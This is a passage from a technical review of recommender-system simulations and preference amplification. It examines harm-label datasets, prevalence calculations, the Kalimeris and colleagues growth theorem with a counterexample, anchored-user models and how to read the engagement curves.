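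These numbers cover only content that breaks the rules, not borderline material, which could well make up more than 1% of the catalogue. It is best to treat the 1% as an assumption and vary it. Kalimeris and colleagues tried values as low as 0.1%.

They also used real ratings. MovieLens 10M is a public dataset in which 69,878 users of a film recommendation site rated 10,677 films, and a Yahoo dataset contains 5,400 people's ratings of 1,000 songs. They kept only the 50 people with the most ratings in each dataset, which left 10,208 films and 982 songs. They counted ratings of at least 3.5 out of 5 as likes and used matrix factorization to turn the likes into user and item vectors.

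Neither dataset has harm labels for its films or songs, so the real data can show only that recommendations narrow around whatever a user already liked. They can't support the claim in the paper's introduction that both synthetic and real data show the system moving towards problematic content for users with an initial affinity for it. The simulated evidence about problematic content comes entirely from synthetic catalogues.

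### Testing the catalogue before the loop runs

If a user has the same value, u, on all 15 features and the recommender's sharpness β is 1, the softmax gives each item a weight of e to the power of its score. Problematic items' share of the recommendations at the first step is their share of the total weight.

The score is u times the sum of the item's features, so the weight is a product of 15 terms of the form e^(ux), where x is one feature. Because the features are independent, the average weight is the average of one such term raised to the 15th power. For a feature spread evenly between a and b, that average is

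mean of e^(ux) = (e^(ub) − e^(ua)) / (u(b − a)).

At u = 0.15, this gives (e^0.15 − e^0.12)/0.03 = 1.1446 for problematic items and (e^0.12 − e^−0.15)/0.27 = 0.9881 for regular ones. Raising these to the 15th power widens the gap, giving 7.58 and 0.836. The 1,000 problematic items then have a total weight of about 7,580 and the 99,000 regular items about 82,700, so problematic items get 8.4% of recommendations.

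| User's value on every feature | Average weight, problematic | Average weight, regular | Problematic share of feed at α = 1% | Share at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.15 | 7.58 | 0.836 | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 859 | 0.781 | 92% | 52% |

A user's values of 0.15 on 15 features add up to a substantial interest because the features all point the same way. The recommender already predicts an 88% chance that this user will like a typical problematic item, compared with 44% for a typical regular one. In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, the user vector grows at every step, which moves such a user from the middle row towards the bottom one.

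The table also shows why removing problematic items helps some users much more than others. A tenfold cut in prevalence divides the *odds* of seeing a problematic item by about ten. When problematic items are a small share of the feed, that share also falls about tenfold, from 8.4% to 0.9%. For the user at 0.5, the odds fall from about 11 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, so problematic items still make up more than half the feed.

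The number of features matters as much as prevalence. With u = 0.15 and α = 1%, the starting share is 2.1% for 5 features, 8.4% for 15, 45% for 30 and 99% for 60. Kalimeris and colleagues ran all four sizes and found that, in the mixture, the user vector hardly moved in some of these runs. They attribute this to the recommender's probability already being concentrated on the problematic items at the start. A researcher who looked only at the change over time might conclude that a larger model protects users, when the harm was already complete at step zero.

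The formula multiplies u by the sharpness β, so raising β from 0.5 to 2 raises the initial share of problematic recommendations for the user at 0.15 from 3% to 43%.

If a single feature, such as violence, marks an item as problematic and the other 14 are spread between −1 and 1 for every item, those 14 cancel out of the comparison between problematic and other items. The user at 0.15 then starts with 1.2% problematic recommendations instead of 8.4%, and the user at 0.5 with 1.6% instead of 92%. A user would need a value of about 3.5 on the violence feature to start with 8.4%.

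So in the mixture results, Kalimeris and colleagues' finding that the recommender efficiently surfaces rare problematic items depends on defining harm as extreme on every feature, although their proof that the user vector grows does not. They also plotted a two-feature example in which high values of the second feature alone mark the rare 10% of items. After 100 steps at β = 2, recommendations were starting to concentrate on those items. At β = 0.5, recommendations had gathered at the border between common and rare items, and the recommender could not yet surface the rare ones efficiently.

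The same test works on real data without a formula. For each starting user, the test computes the softmax over the whole catalogue, adds up the probabilities of the labelled items and compares the total with α. If most users' totals are far above α at the start, the harm comes from the catalogue or the choice of users, and the feedback loop can add little to it.

### Labels from parental guides

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) combines real ratings from the larger MovieLens 25M with harm labels from the parental guide on the film website IMDb. IMDb uses its users' votes to rate each film None, Mild, Moderate or Severe in five categories: sex and nudity; violence and gore; profanity; alcohol, drugs and smoking; and frightening scenes. Chee and colleagues count a film as harmful if it is Severe in any category.

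This is better than a made-up region of feature space because the label came from people who had seen the films and is independent of the item vectors. But the label is broad, so a comedy with constant swearing counts the same as a film with graphic torture.

It also makes harmful content common. Chee and colleagues split the data into action, adventure, comedy, fantasy and science fiction, and kept the 100 most-rated films in each. In their model, the recommender never shows a harmful film, but users can still choose one organically, meaning without following a recommendation. Their published averages imply that when the recommender picked films at random, harmful films made up about 32% of organic choices in the action set and 11% in the fantasy set. Any comparison with the mixture's results has to allow for this.

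The learned vectors fit the ratings poorly, with a typical prediction error between 1.39 and 1.86 stars, depending on the genre. MovieLens ratings mostly fall within about a star of their average, so predicting the average for every film would probably have done better. The simulated users are based on real people's histories, but they may not share those people's tastes closely.

### Content warnings for films and fan fiction

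*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian et al., 2025) introduces two datasets with much finer labels. One joins MovieLens 25M to Does the Dog Die?, a website where visitors vote on whether a film contains something people may want to avoid. This joined dataset has 32,604 films, 162,541 users, about 23 million ratings and 137 possible warnings. A warning counts as present if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and absent if at least 75% are "no".

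Of the roughly 4.5 million combinations of a film and a warning, 79% have no votes. Kovacs and colleagues count these as "no" and report a warning density of 3.5%. Among combinations with votes, the density is 16%. The true density is probably between the two, since people are more likely to vote on a warning that seems relevant to the film. A simulation that takes its prevalence from these data could be wrong by a factor of nearly five.

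The other dataset covers 306,111 stories from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site, with about 46 million likes from 1.3 million users. The 36 warnings come from an earlier project that sorted the site's user-written tags into categories. The sensitive material is often the main reason people read these stories, and 57% of the stories carry the pornography label. The site records likes but no dislikes, so a story that a reader hated looks the same in the data as one they never saw.

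| Source | What it labels | Who decides | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalimeris and colleagues' mixture | Items above 0.8 on all 15 features | The researcher | 1%, by choice |
| Chee and colleagues | Films rated Severe in any of five categories | IMDb users' votes | About 11% to 32% of organic choices with random recommendations |
| Kovacs and colleagues, films | 137 separate warnings | Website visitors' votes | 19% of films for blood or gore |
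| Kovacs and colleagues, fan fiction | 36 separate warnings | User-written tags | 57% of stories for pornography |

A researcher studying affinity has to pick the warnings for which growing interest would itself be a problem, such as hate speech or torture, and leave out the rest. The list for films also includes shower scenes, honking cars and characters who fart or spit. Kovacs and colleagues want people to be able to avoid what upsets them, and they say that sensitive content should not simply be banned. Someone who is distressed by animal deaths, for example, suffers if the recommender keeps showing them films with such scenes. The concern about preference amplification is almost the opposite, that a person may come to want more of something, which is an unlikely worry with animal deaths in films.

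*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes harm depend on the viewer as well as the film. It converts IMDb's levels to numbers from 0 to 3 and defines 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore. Each sensitivity has a weight for each of the five IMDb categories, and a film's risk is the weighted average of its levels divided by 3. For example, if the aversion to gore had a weight of 0.8 on violence and 0.2 on frightening scenes, a film with levels 3 and 1 in those categories would have a risk of (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1)/3 = 0.87. A matching warning from Does the Dog Die? sets the risk to 1 instead, which covers triggers such as needles that IMDb's categories miss.

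With labels like these, each simulated user has their own α, so no single prevalence applies to the whole catalogue. The scheme covers 24,408 films and, with a similar score based on age ratings, 9,722 games. It suits research on unwanted exposure better than research on drift, since it takes the user's sensitivities as given. But researchers could use it in a simulation to test whether a user's affinity for gore grows while their sensitivity to it stays the same.

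These sources don't help much with extremism or misinformation. Kovacs and colleagues cite separate collections of conspiracy videos, fact-checked tweets and hateful comments, and two studies that linked misinformation labels to recommendation data. Platforms have labels for their own content, but these contain mistakes too. Meta sometimes has two people review the same sampled post, with a third to settle disagreements. It reported that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook were correct in mid-2026.

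Labelling errors matter more when problematic content is rare. If a classifier finds all 1,000 problematic items in a catalogue of 100,000 but also flags 1% of the other 99,000, then 990 of the items it flags, about half, are harmless. If the simulation treats these labels as correct, the increase in affinity it measures will partly be for harmless items.

### What one round of recommendations does

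Kovacs and colleagues used their datasets to test whether standard recommenders amplify content that carries warnings. They trained each recommender once, generated 100 recommendations for each of 1,000 random users, and compared the proportion of recommendations with a warning to the proportion in the user's history. For the film data, "history" meant the quarter of films that the user rated highest. If 10% of those films have gore and 15% of the recommendations do, amplification is +50%.

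The personalized recommenders amplified warned content least. On films, recommending the titles with the highest average ratings to everyone amplified it most, and a matrix factorization model recommended fewer warned films than users had in their histories. On fan fiction, random recommendations amplified it most when averaged over all warnings, and another form of matrix factorization consistently reduced it.

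This is weak evidence against the idea that personalization always pushes people towards sensitive material, partly because the recommenders were too inaccurate to find what people like, including any problematic content they like. Of the 100 films recommended to each user, on average about 0.02 were among the highly rated films that Kovacs and colleagues had held back for testing. On a tenth of the fan fiction data, the personalized model's top 100 was barely more accurate than random choice, and a plain list of the most-liked stories was 13 times as accurate.

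Missing votes could also distort the film result. Obscure films are less likely to have votes, and films without votes count as having no warnings, so a recommender that favours obscure films would look safer than it is. Repeating the comparison on films with enough votes would show how much the missing votes affect the result.

The amplification score also gives heavy weight to small changes from a low starting share. A user who goes from 2% warned content to 4% scores +100%, while one who goes from 50% to 60% scores only +20%, although the second user sees five times as many additional warned items. To avoid dividing by zero, Kovacs and colleagues count a user with no warned items as having one. Averaging over 137 warnings gives the rarest warning as much influence as gore.

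There is also only one round, so users don't respond, the recommenders don't retrain and tastes don't change. The result describes the starting point of a feedback loop, much like the calculation for the mixture. A recommender that reduces gore in the first round could still increase it over the next fifty.

### Who the first users are

In their main synthetic setup, Kalimeris and colleagues give each user 15 random values between −0.3 and 0.3. With values this small, the recommender chooses almost at random at first. In the mixture at β = 1, a typical user starts with about 0.9% problematic recommendations, and about two-thirds of users start between 0.5% and 1.8%. This is close to the catalogue share of 1%, so any large rise afterwards comes from the loop.

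For their tests of interventions, they instead start users with positive values on every feature, to study people who are interested in problematic content. If the values average 0.15, these users start at about 8.4%. Only one random user in 32,768 would have positive values on all 15 features. This choice is reasonable for studying what happens to people at risk, but the results don't show how many people are at risk. The paper is also unclear about which users the other mixture runs contain. The main text describes random values, but an appendix says the mixture's users are built to have positive values. Anyone trying to reproduce the curves needs to know which is right, because the two kinds of user start about ninefold apart.

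With real data, Kalimeris and colleagues start from the 50 heaviest raters, whose many ratings let the model estimate their tastes fairly well. But these people are only about one in 1,400 MovieLens users, and together they had rated 96% of the films. Someone who watches so widely is a poor stand-in for a person with a narrow and growing interest in one kind of content. Chee and colleagues draw their 100 users per genre at random from the 1,000 people who had rated the most of its 100 films, which is less extreme but has the same bias. They also use each person's learned vector as the anchor, so an error in the starting taste never disappears.

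The starting population can change the direction of the result, as it did in Davidson and Ye's simulations of radicalisation. A safer design includes users with a wide range of starting affinities and reports results separately for each level of starting affinity, so readers can see whether the loop affects everyone or only people who already liked the content.

### What real ratings add

Such data are called semi-synthetic because the user and item vectors come from real ratings, while the researcher invents the rules for how users behave. Their main benefit is a realistic arrangement of items. Violent films differ from one another and overlap with thrillers, war films and comedies, so a user who likes one may not like them all. The mix of tastes is also more realistic than independent random numbers would produce.

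The harm label still has to come from outside the vectors, as it does for Chee and colleagues and for Kovacs and colleagues. Matrix factorization fits only the inner products, so a researcher can rotate all the user and item vectors together without changing any prediction. A rule like "above 0.8 on every feature" would then pick out different films, even though the films and users were the same.

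Real ratings also depend on how people came to give them. *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues, 2022) lists several resulting biases. People mostly rate things they expected to like, popular items are overrepresented, and users often never learn about items that an earlier recommender did not show them. Only one of the simulators in the survey includes an attempt to remove such biases.

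The gore ratings collected by Kovacs and colleagues may show the first of these. Films with the blood and gore warning are rated 0.15 stars lower on average than films without it. Yet 57% of a sample of 1,000 users rated the gory films they had seen higher than their other films (one sentence in the paper reverses this, but the caption and the argument make the direction clear). One explanation is that people who dislike gore avoid it, so most of their dislike is missing from the data. A model trained on these ratings would then overestimate how much the average person enjoys gore, and a simulation built on it would start too many users with a positive affinity. The Yahoo data partly address this problem for music, because they include ratings of randomly selected songs as well as songs that users chose.

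Chee and colleagues point out the more basic limit that past ratings do not show how someone would have reacted to an item they never saw. The real data determine only where the simulated users and items start.

Stavinova and colleagues also found no agreed method for checking that synthetic data are realistic enough. A sensible test is to rank the same recommenders by performance on synthetic and real data and see whether the rankings match. In some published comparisons they do not. One study did report matching rankings, but its accuracy scores were nearly zero and it did not report how much they varied between runs.

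Some designs fall between the mixture and a full set of real ratings. One news simulator in the survey fits its item positions to BBC articles and gives its users random tastes. A similar design for problematic content would take features from real videos, including borderline ones, and have people label the videos. The researcher would still have to invent the users, but could measure the distance between ordinary, borderline and problematic items instead of assuming it.

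## A matrix factorization model in which every preference grows

Kalimeris and colleagues combine a matrix factorization recommender with users who reinforce their own preferences, and prove that the user vector gets longer at every step unless it starts at exactly zero. The proof is short, and its conclusion comes mostly from one assumption about how users respond.

### The recommender's update

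The recommender works as in the street-fight example. For a user with vector u, an item with a fixed vector x has the score s = u·x. The sigmoid σ(s) gives the predicted chance of a like, and the softmax with sharpness β gives f(x), the chance that the recommender shows the item.

After a response, the recommender corrects u by the learning rule from that example, which is a step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, on the log loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. Kalimeris and colleagues average this step over every item the recommender might show and every response the user might give. If π(x) is the user's true chance of liking item x, the expected update is

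new u = u + η × the sum over all items of f(x) × [π(x) − σ(s)] × x.

The term in brackets is the difference between the true probability and the predicted one. If it were zero for every item, u would stop changing.

### The γ-sensitive user

The size of the gap depends on a drift function, r(z) = K·z·e^(−z²), where z is the item's score and K is about 2.33, which makes the function's maximum 1. The function is zero at a score of zero, reaches its maximum at a score of about 0.71, and then falls towards zero. Negative scores give the same values with a minus sign. Kalimeris and colleagues justify the fall by reasoning that people with a firm opinion of something are unlikely to change it much.

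A user is γ-sensitive, for some γ between 0 and 1, if at every step and for every item

π(x) − σ(s) = γ × (room left) × r(s).

The room left is 1 − σ(s) for a positive score and σ(s) for a negative one, so the true chance stays between 0% and 100%. The table shows the rule with γ = 0.5 for the three clips from the first example and two others.

| Clip | Score | Predicted chance of a like | Drift function | True chance of a like |
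|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm favourite | 2.0 | 88% | 0.09 | 89% |
| Sketch comedy | 1.0 | 73% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Stunt compilation | 0.7 | 67% | 1.00 | 83% |
| Graphic street fight | 0.4 | 60% | 0.79 | 76% |
| A mildly disliked clip | −0.4 | 40% | −0.79 | 24% |

The user always likes the liked clips more than the recommender expects, and the disliked clip less.

### One feature and two items

The smallest version has one feature, say violence, and two items, a street fight at +1 and its opposite at −1. The user vector is then a single number. Suppose it starts at 0.30, with γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1.

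The predicted chance of liking the fight is σ(0.30) = 57%. The drift function is 2.33 × 0.30 × e^(−0.09) = 0.64 and the room left below 100% is 0.43, so the gap between the true and predicted chances is 0.5 × 0.43 × 0.64 = 0.14 and the true chance is 71%. The user value rises by 0.14 on average, to 0.44, whether the recommender shows the fight or the opposite item, because the user likes the fight more often than predicted and the opposite item less often, and both differences raise the value.

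| Step | User value | Predicted chance of liking the fight | True chance | Chance that the recommender shows it, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 57% | 71% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% | 77% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 65% | 82% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 68% | 84% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 72% | 85% | 87% |

Both items here shift the user value equally and in the same direction, so the recommender's sharpness has no effect on that value. It affects only the last column.

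The growth soon slows. The value is 1.42 after ten steps and reaches 2 after about 50, when each further step adds only 0.005. It takes nearly 8,000 steps to reach 3 and over 12 million to reach 4. Although the value has no upper limit in theory, it practically stops growing between 2 and 3 in any simulation of normal length.

### Why the user vector gets longer

The general proof needs only one fact about the γ-sensitive user: the gap has the same sign as the score and is zero only when the score is zero.

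At a fixed point the update adds nothing, so the sum of f(x) × gap × x over all items is the zero vector. Taking the inner product of that sum with u turns each x into the item's score, which gives

the sum over all items of f(x) × gap × s = 0.

Every f(x) is positive, and gap × s is positive unless the score is zero. A sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so at a fixed point the user's score for every item is zero.

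If the item features span the space, so that every direction of taste affects the score of at least one item, only u = 0 gives every item a score of zero. Large catalogues with varied items normally meet this condition. It would fail if every clip contained equal amounts of comedy and violence, because a user at (1, −1) would then have a score of zero for every clip, and their preferences would never change.

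The same sum shows that the vector gets longer. If D is the sum of f(x) × gap × x, the new vector is u + ηD, and its squared length is

|u|² + 2η(u·D) + η²|D|².

The middle term contains the sum from the previous argument, which is positive whenever at least one score is nonzero, and the last term cannot be negative. The new vector is therefore longer than the old one for any positive learning rate. Kalimeris and colleagues reach the same result by writing the update as multiplication by a matrix whose eigenvalues are all greater than 1.

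Zero is therefore a fixed point, since a user who starts with no preferences stays that way, but every other user moves away from it. Bhagat and colleagues write in their summary that no fixed point exists, which is slightly too strong.

A vector that gets longer at every step may still approach a limit. With a constant learning rate, its length grows without bound because, for any given length, the squared length rises by at least some fixed amount per step until the vector reaches that length. But the theorem also covers shrinking learning rates. If the rate in the one-feature example halves at each step, the user value rises every time but levels off at about 0.6.

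### What happens to individual scores

Kalimeris and colleagues also claim that when the features are decorrelated, every non-zero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero. Decorrelated here means that, across the catalogue, the squares of each feature's values sum to 1 and the products of any two different features' values sum to 0. Equivalently, XXᵀ is the identity matrix, where the columns of X are the item vectors.

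The claim is true if there are as many items as features. The item vectors are then perpendicular, so a response to one item changes only that item's score, multiplying it by a number greater than 1. With more items than features, as in any real catalogue, the item vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and a response to one item changes the scores of others. The last step of the printed proof is wrong in this case because it also treats XᵀX as the identity matrix, which is correct only when the numbers of items and features are equal.

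Three items with two features are enough for a counterexample. The item vectors are 120 degrees apart and each has length 0.82, so the features are decorrelated. The user starts out almost neutral about item A, likes B and dislikes C. The parameters are β = 1, γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1.

| Step | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Sum of squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 0.687 | −0.727 | 1.00 |
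| 1 | 0.021 | 0.755 | −0.776 | 1.17 |
| 2 | −0.001 | 0.823 | −0.822 | 1.35 |

The recommender shows B most often, and each response to B moves the user vector away from A. After two steps, the user's slight liking for A has become a slight dislike. The sum of squared scores must still rise because, with decorrelated features, it equals the squared length of the user vector, which grows. So preferences grow stronger overall, but a weak preference can shrink or reverse. If A were the problematic item, this user would have lost interest in it.

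A user's affinity for an item can grow without their exposure to it growing. The softmax depends on β times the scores, so doubling the length of the user vector without changing its direction has the same effect on the feed as doubling β. For the user at (1, 0.4) in the first example, moving to (2, 0.8) raises the predicted chance of liking the street fight from 60% to 69%. But at β = 1, the fight's share of the feed falls from 24% to 16%, because the comedy sketch's score rises by more. The theorem is about the vector's length, but whether a user sees more problematic content depends mainly on its direction. Under the rule of Dean and Morgenstern, which keeps every user vector at length 1, a user with one feature would start at +1 or −1 and stay there.

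### Where the growth comes from

The proof doesn't use the exact shape of the drift function. Any user whose true response is always on the more extreme side of the recommender's prediction will have a growing vector. This partly answers Kalimeris and colleagues' open question of how wide a class of user behaviour rules out a stable fixed point. It also means the growth follows almost directly from the assumption. Reversing the sign of the gap, so that users respond slightly less strongly than predicted, takes the one-feature user from 0.30 to 0.16, 0.08 and 0.03 and makes zero stable.

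Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge this openly, calling reinforcement their "main assumption" and concluding only that a recommender can amplify preferences "for certain user behaviors". The paper is less clear about sensitivity. It describes sensitivity as a bound on how far the user can depart from the prediction, but the definition sets the departure *equal* to a particular non-zero amount. If it were only a bound, a user who didn't depart from the prediction at all would qualify, the recommender would have nothing to correct, and that user's vector would not change.

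The definition is also unusual because it gives the user no taste apart from the recommender's estimate. In the one-feature example, the true chance of liking the fight starts at 71% and the recommender predicts 57%. If the true chance had stayed at 71%, this would be ordinary learning, and the user value would have reached 0.68 after four steps and then approached 0.90, where the prediction is also 71%. In the Kalimeris model, the true chance rises each time the prediction does, so the prediction never reaches it.

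This has strange consequences. If the platform deleted the user's profile and reset u to zero, the user would immediately have a 50% chance of liking every item. A person who used two platforms would have two different sets of true tastes. The recommender can underestimate how strongly a user likes or dislikes something, but it can never mistake a like for a dislike.

The problem is easier to see when responses are random. The theorem describes the average update, but a working recommender learns from actual likes and skips. At a learning rate of 1, the user at 0.30 has a 29% chance of skipping the fight when it comes up. A skip moves the recommender's estimate to −0.27, and the true chance of liking the fight then falls from 71% to 30%, so a single skip turns a user who liked fights into one who dislikes them. A smaller learning rate makes this less likely, but the user's taste still shifts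 with every error in the estimate.

The estimate can be read more sympathetically as a stand-in for the user's current taste. On this reading, the estimate is already accurate, the user likes each item slightly more after seeing it, and the recommender then updates the estimate to match. A simulation can make this explicit by giving the user a separate taste w, moving w by the gap formula evaluated at w, and having the recommender learn w from the user's responses. In the one-feature case, w then goes through the same values, 0.30, 0.44, 0.60 and so on, and the estimate lags behind it. This removes the strange consequences but not the growth. The growth therefore comes from the outward push and the lack of anything to pull the user back, rather than from the tie to the recommender's estimate, though that tie is still a flaw in the model.

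Jiang and colleagues' earlier model kept a user's taste separate from the system's estimate of it. Kalimeris and colleagues object that this model treats items as independent and has no systematic way of choosing what to recommend. Their own model fixes both problems but no longer separates taste from the estimate.

Related models of opinion instead base the push on the difference between what a person is shown and what they currently believe. In *When Pull Turns to Shove*, Sabin-Miller and Abrams (2020) model political beliefs with a curve that also rises and then falls, which Kalimeris and colleagues cite as a precedent for the drift function. Messages within a certain distance of a person's belief attract, and those further away repel. On a scale from −1 to +1, if everyone keeps hearing a message at 0.25 and the repulsion distance is 1, people who start above −0.75 converge on 0.25, and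 those who start below −0.75 move to −1. If each person hears only messages that match their own belief, nobody changes. In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) deliberately use this difference too, so that content matching a user's view causes no amplification.

In the Kalimeris model, the score itself drives the change in preference, so an item that already matches a user's taste still strengthens it. A person who loves cooking videos and sees only cooking videos would love them a little more each time. The Sabin-Miller and Abrams model would predict no change. Neither model bases its assumption on data about what people do after watching problematic content.

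### Adding an anchor

An anchoring term, like the ones in the earlier comparison of drift rules, pulls the user's taste back toward a fixed value. In the version with a separate taste w, the term adds a × (0.30 − w) to each step, where a is the anchoring weight. As w gets large, the outward push shrinks and the pull back grows, so the two must balance at some value of w.

| Anchoring weight a | Taste settles at | True chance of liking the fight |
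|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | approaches 100% |
| 0.01 | 1.74 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 69% |

These are stable fixed points, and the recommender's estimate settles at the same values. The last column is lower than in the earlier table because w now determines the true chance directly. With a weight of even 0.01, the theorem's conclusion no longer holds, but the user's taste still grows to nearly six times its starting value, which a platform might find just as worrying as unlimited growth.

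A weak anchor can also leave more than one resting point. With a = 0.1, a user whose taste falls below about −0.07 settles at −0.95 instead of returning to the positive side, because below that threshold the push towards dislike is stronger than the anchor.

Chee and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2021 model, later adopted anchored users. An anchored user's fixed point is a weighted average of the user's inherent taste and the items the user chooses. They prove that there is exactly one such point if the item vectors are short enough, and say that this condition can always be met by shrinking the items and enlarging the inherent taste by the same factor. This rescaling does not work in general, because the condition also limits the product of the item and taste vectors' lengths, which rescaling leaves unchanged. A simulation with anchored users should therefore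 start the same user from several different tastes, to check whether the user always ends at the same point.

Anchoring users to their original opinions doesn't guarantee an equilibrium if the recommender can keep showing more extreme items. For one user and one topic, Mariano and Frasca's equation makes the opinion x change at the rate a(x₀ − x) + (v − x), where x₀ is the original opinion, a is the strength of the anchor and v is the position of the recommended content. If a = 0.1, x₀ = 0.2 and the recommender always picks content 5% more extreme than the user's current opinion, the opinion settles at 0.4. If the content is at least 10% more extreme, the outward push is at least as strong as the anchor, and the opinion grows until the catalogue runs out of more extreme items. Mariano and Frasca show that a platform optimising for engagement could arrive at an unstable policy if its objective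 does not penalise polarisation and strong recommendations heavily enough.

### Low prevalence, mild drift and the missing rate

The theorem is still useful to someone who accepts reinforcement as a description of users, because it shows that mild drift is not necessarily harmless. The vector grows for any γ above zero, although more slowly when γ is small. With γ = 0.05, the one-feature user takes about 40 steps to reach 0.93, compared with four steps at 0.5.

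Making problematic items rare does not protect users in this model. The proof places no condition on prevalence, so making the items rarer cannot create a stable fixed point as long as the remaining catalogue still spans the space. In the one-feature example, prevalence doesn't affect how fast the user value grows. If only 1% of items are fights and 99% are their opposite, the user value still goes from 0.30 to 0.93 in four steps. At β = 1, the share of fights in the feed rises from 1.8% to 6.1% over those steps, and it reaches 36% when the user value is 2.

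That example overstates the effect of rare items. The user sees very few fights, so the recommender learns mostly from the user's dislike of the opposite items, which is the same as liking fights when there is only one feature. A more realistic version sets the other 99% of items to zero on the violence feature, so reactions to them carry no information about violence. The user's taste for fights still grows, but only through the few fights the recommender shows. Going from 0.30 to 0.93 then takes about 220 steps instead of four, and roughly 2,200 if fights make up 0.1% of items.

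The theorem applies equally to all these cases because it gives no rate of growth, which Kalimeris and colleagues list as an open question. The rate can depend even on the units of the features. Suppose a researcher rescales the features of a 100,000-item catalogue to make them decorrelated in the exact sense above, and adjusts the user vector so that every initial prediction stays the same. At a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.5, with a recommender that starts out choosing almost at random, the user vector would need more than 100,000 steps to double in length, compared with two in the one-feature example.

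## Running the loop and reading the engagement curves

The theorem gives no rate of growth, so Kalimeris and colleagues ran their model to see how far preferences and recommendations move in a limited number of steps. The main runs use 15 features and a learning rate of 1, and last 200 steps on the synthetic catalogues and 750 on the film and song data. One group of runs uses values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the recommender's sharpness β, with user sensitivity γ fixed at 0.5. The other uses values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for γ, with β fixed at 1. Each synthetic run has ten random starting tastes, and each run on real data covers the 50 heaviest raters. The plots show means and standard deviations.

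These runs use the averaged update, so they are deterministic after the start, and two users with the same starting vector would follow the same path. The spread on the plots comes from differences in starting taste, not from chance during the run.

### What the three curves measure

The length of the user vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a user at (1, 0.4) has length 1.08. The length grows when likes or dislikes get stronger, whether they are for comedy or violence.

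For the next curve, Kalimeris and colleagues split the catalogue at every step into items with positive scores and items with negative scores, then average the recommender's estimate of the chance of a like in each group. In their model, the user's true chance of liking an item depends only on that estimate, so one curve can represent both. If simulated users have tastes that are separate from the estimate, the estimated and true chances need separate curves.

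Regrouping the items at every step also hides which ones move between the liked and disliked groups. In the earlier counterexample with three items, the user starts out liking A and B, with an average predicted chance of 59%. Two steps later, A's score is slightly negative, so the liked group contains only B and its average is 69%. With A still included, the average would have been 60%, so nearly all of the apparent rise occurs because A left the group. Using a fixed set of test items, chosen before the run, avoids this problem.

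The third curve measures exposure by adding up the chances of being shown for the 5% of items whose vectors are closest in direction to the starting user vector. That is 5,000 synthetic items, about 510 films or 49 songs, depending on the dataset. A random recommender would give them 5% of recommendations. Bhagat and colleagues describe the same curve as the probability that the user will *like* an item from the top 5% of recommendations, which would be a different measure. Winecoff and colleagues reversed a published finding by changing one line in the definition of a measure, so such details matter.

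In the mixture catalogue, the 5,000 items closest to a user with positive tastes include all 1,000 problematic ones, so the third curve can't show whether recommendations narrow towards problematic items or towards ordinary items the user likes.

### How the curves moved

The user vector grew in every run, and the predicted chance of a like moved towards 100% for liked items and 0% for disliked ones. In the one-feature example with γ = 0.5, the user's predicted chance of liking the street fight rose from 57% to about 91% in 200 steps, and most of that rise happened in the first ten.

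Recommendations concentrated on the items closest to the starting taste, and did so faster at high β. But part of the gap between the β curves exists before the loop starts. At step zero, for a typical random user of the uniform catalogue, the closest 5% of items get about 7% of recommendations at β = 0.5 and about 18% at β = 2. The loop accounts for each curve's rise from its starting point.

Comparing only the curves' final values can even get the direction of the effect wrong. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulates two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, with users who follow recommendations anywhere from never to always. On Last.fm, the month-by-month curves show individual consumption narrowing throughout, at every level of reliance on recommendations. Users who relied on them more still ended up with much more varied listening, because they had started from a more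 varied position. The final values alone would therefore suggest that the recommender broadens listening. Consumption narrowed even for users who never followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the only cause.

A sharper recommender (higher β) made the user vector lengthen more slowly on the synthetic catalogues and faster on the films and songs. Kalimeris and colleagues say that a sharp recommender reinforces people's preferences more strongly because it shows them what they already like. This explanation fits the faster narrowing but not the slower growth on the synthetic catalogues.

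The drift function may explain both results. An item lengthens the user vector most when its score is about 0.84 or -0.84, and hardly at all when its score is above 2. Early in a run, most scores are near zero, so a sharp recommender speeds up growth by picking items with higher scores. Later, it picks items with scores so high that the items barely change the user vector.

| Length of user vector | Average score of recommended items, β = 0.5 | Same, β = 2 | Growth per step, β = 0.5 | Same, β = 2 |
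|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (typical start) | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

These are approximate figures for the uniform catalogue at γ = 0.5. The film and song runs would behave like the top row throughout if their scores stayed small. Kalimeris and colleagues don't report the scores, so this is a guess, but a histogram of scores at a few points in the run would show whether it is right. At high β, the feed narrows faster while the user vector grows slowly, so slow growth is not a sign of safety.

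More sensitive users drifted further on all three measures, but in this model γ only sets how fast they drift. The average update is the learning rate times γ times a quantity that depends on the user vector and the catalogue. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore has exactly the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate, and nearly the same effect as running the simulation four times as long. Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that the extent of these effects is "ultimately up to the user", but the platform chooses the learning rate, which affects the average update just as much as γ does. If users were also pulled back toward an anchor, γ would change where they settle as well, because it would set the strength of the outward push relative to that pull.

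### Rare items and the bridge

For the prevalence runs, Kalimeris and colleagues gave users positive tastes on every feature and removed problematic items until these made up 1%, 0.75%, 0.5%, 0.25% or 0.1% of the catalogue. The problematic share of recommendations kept rising during the run in all five cases.

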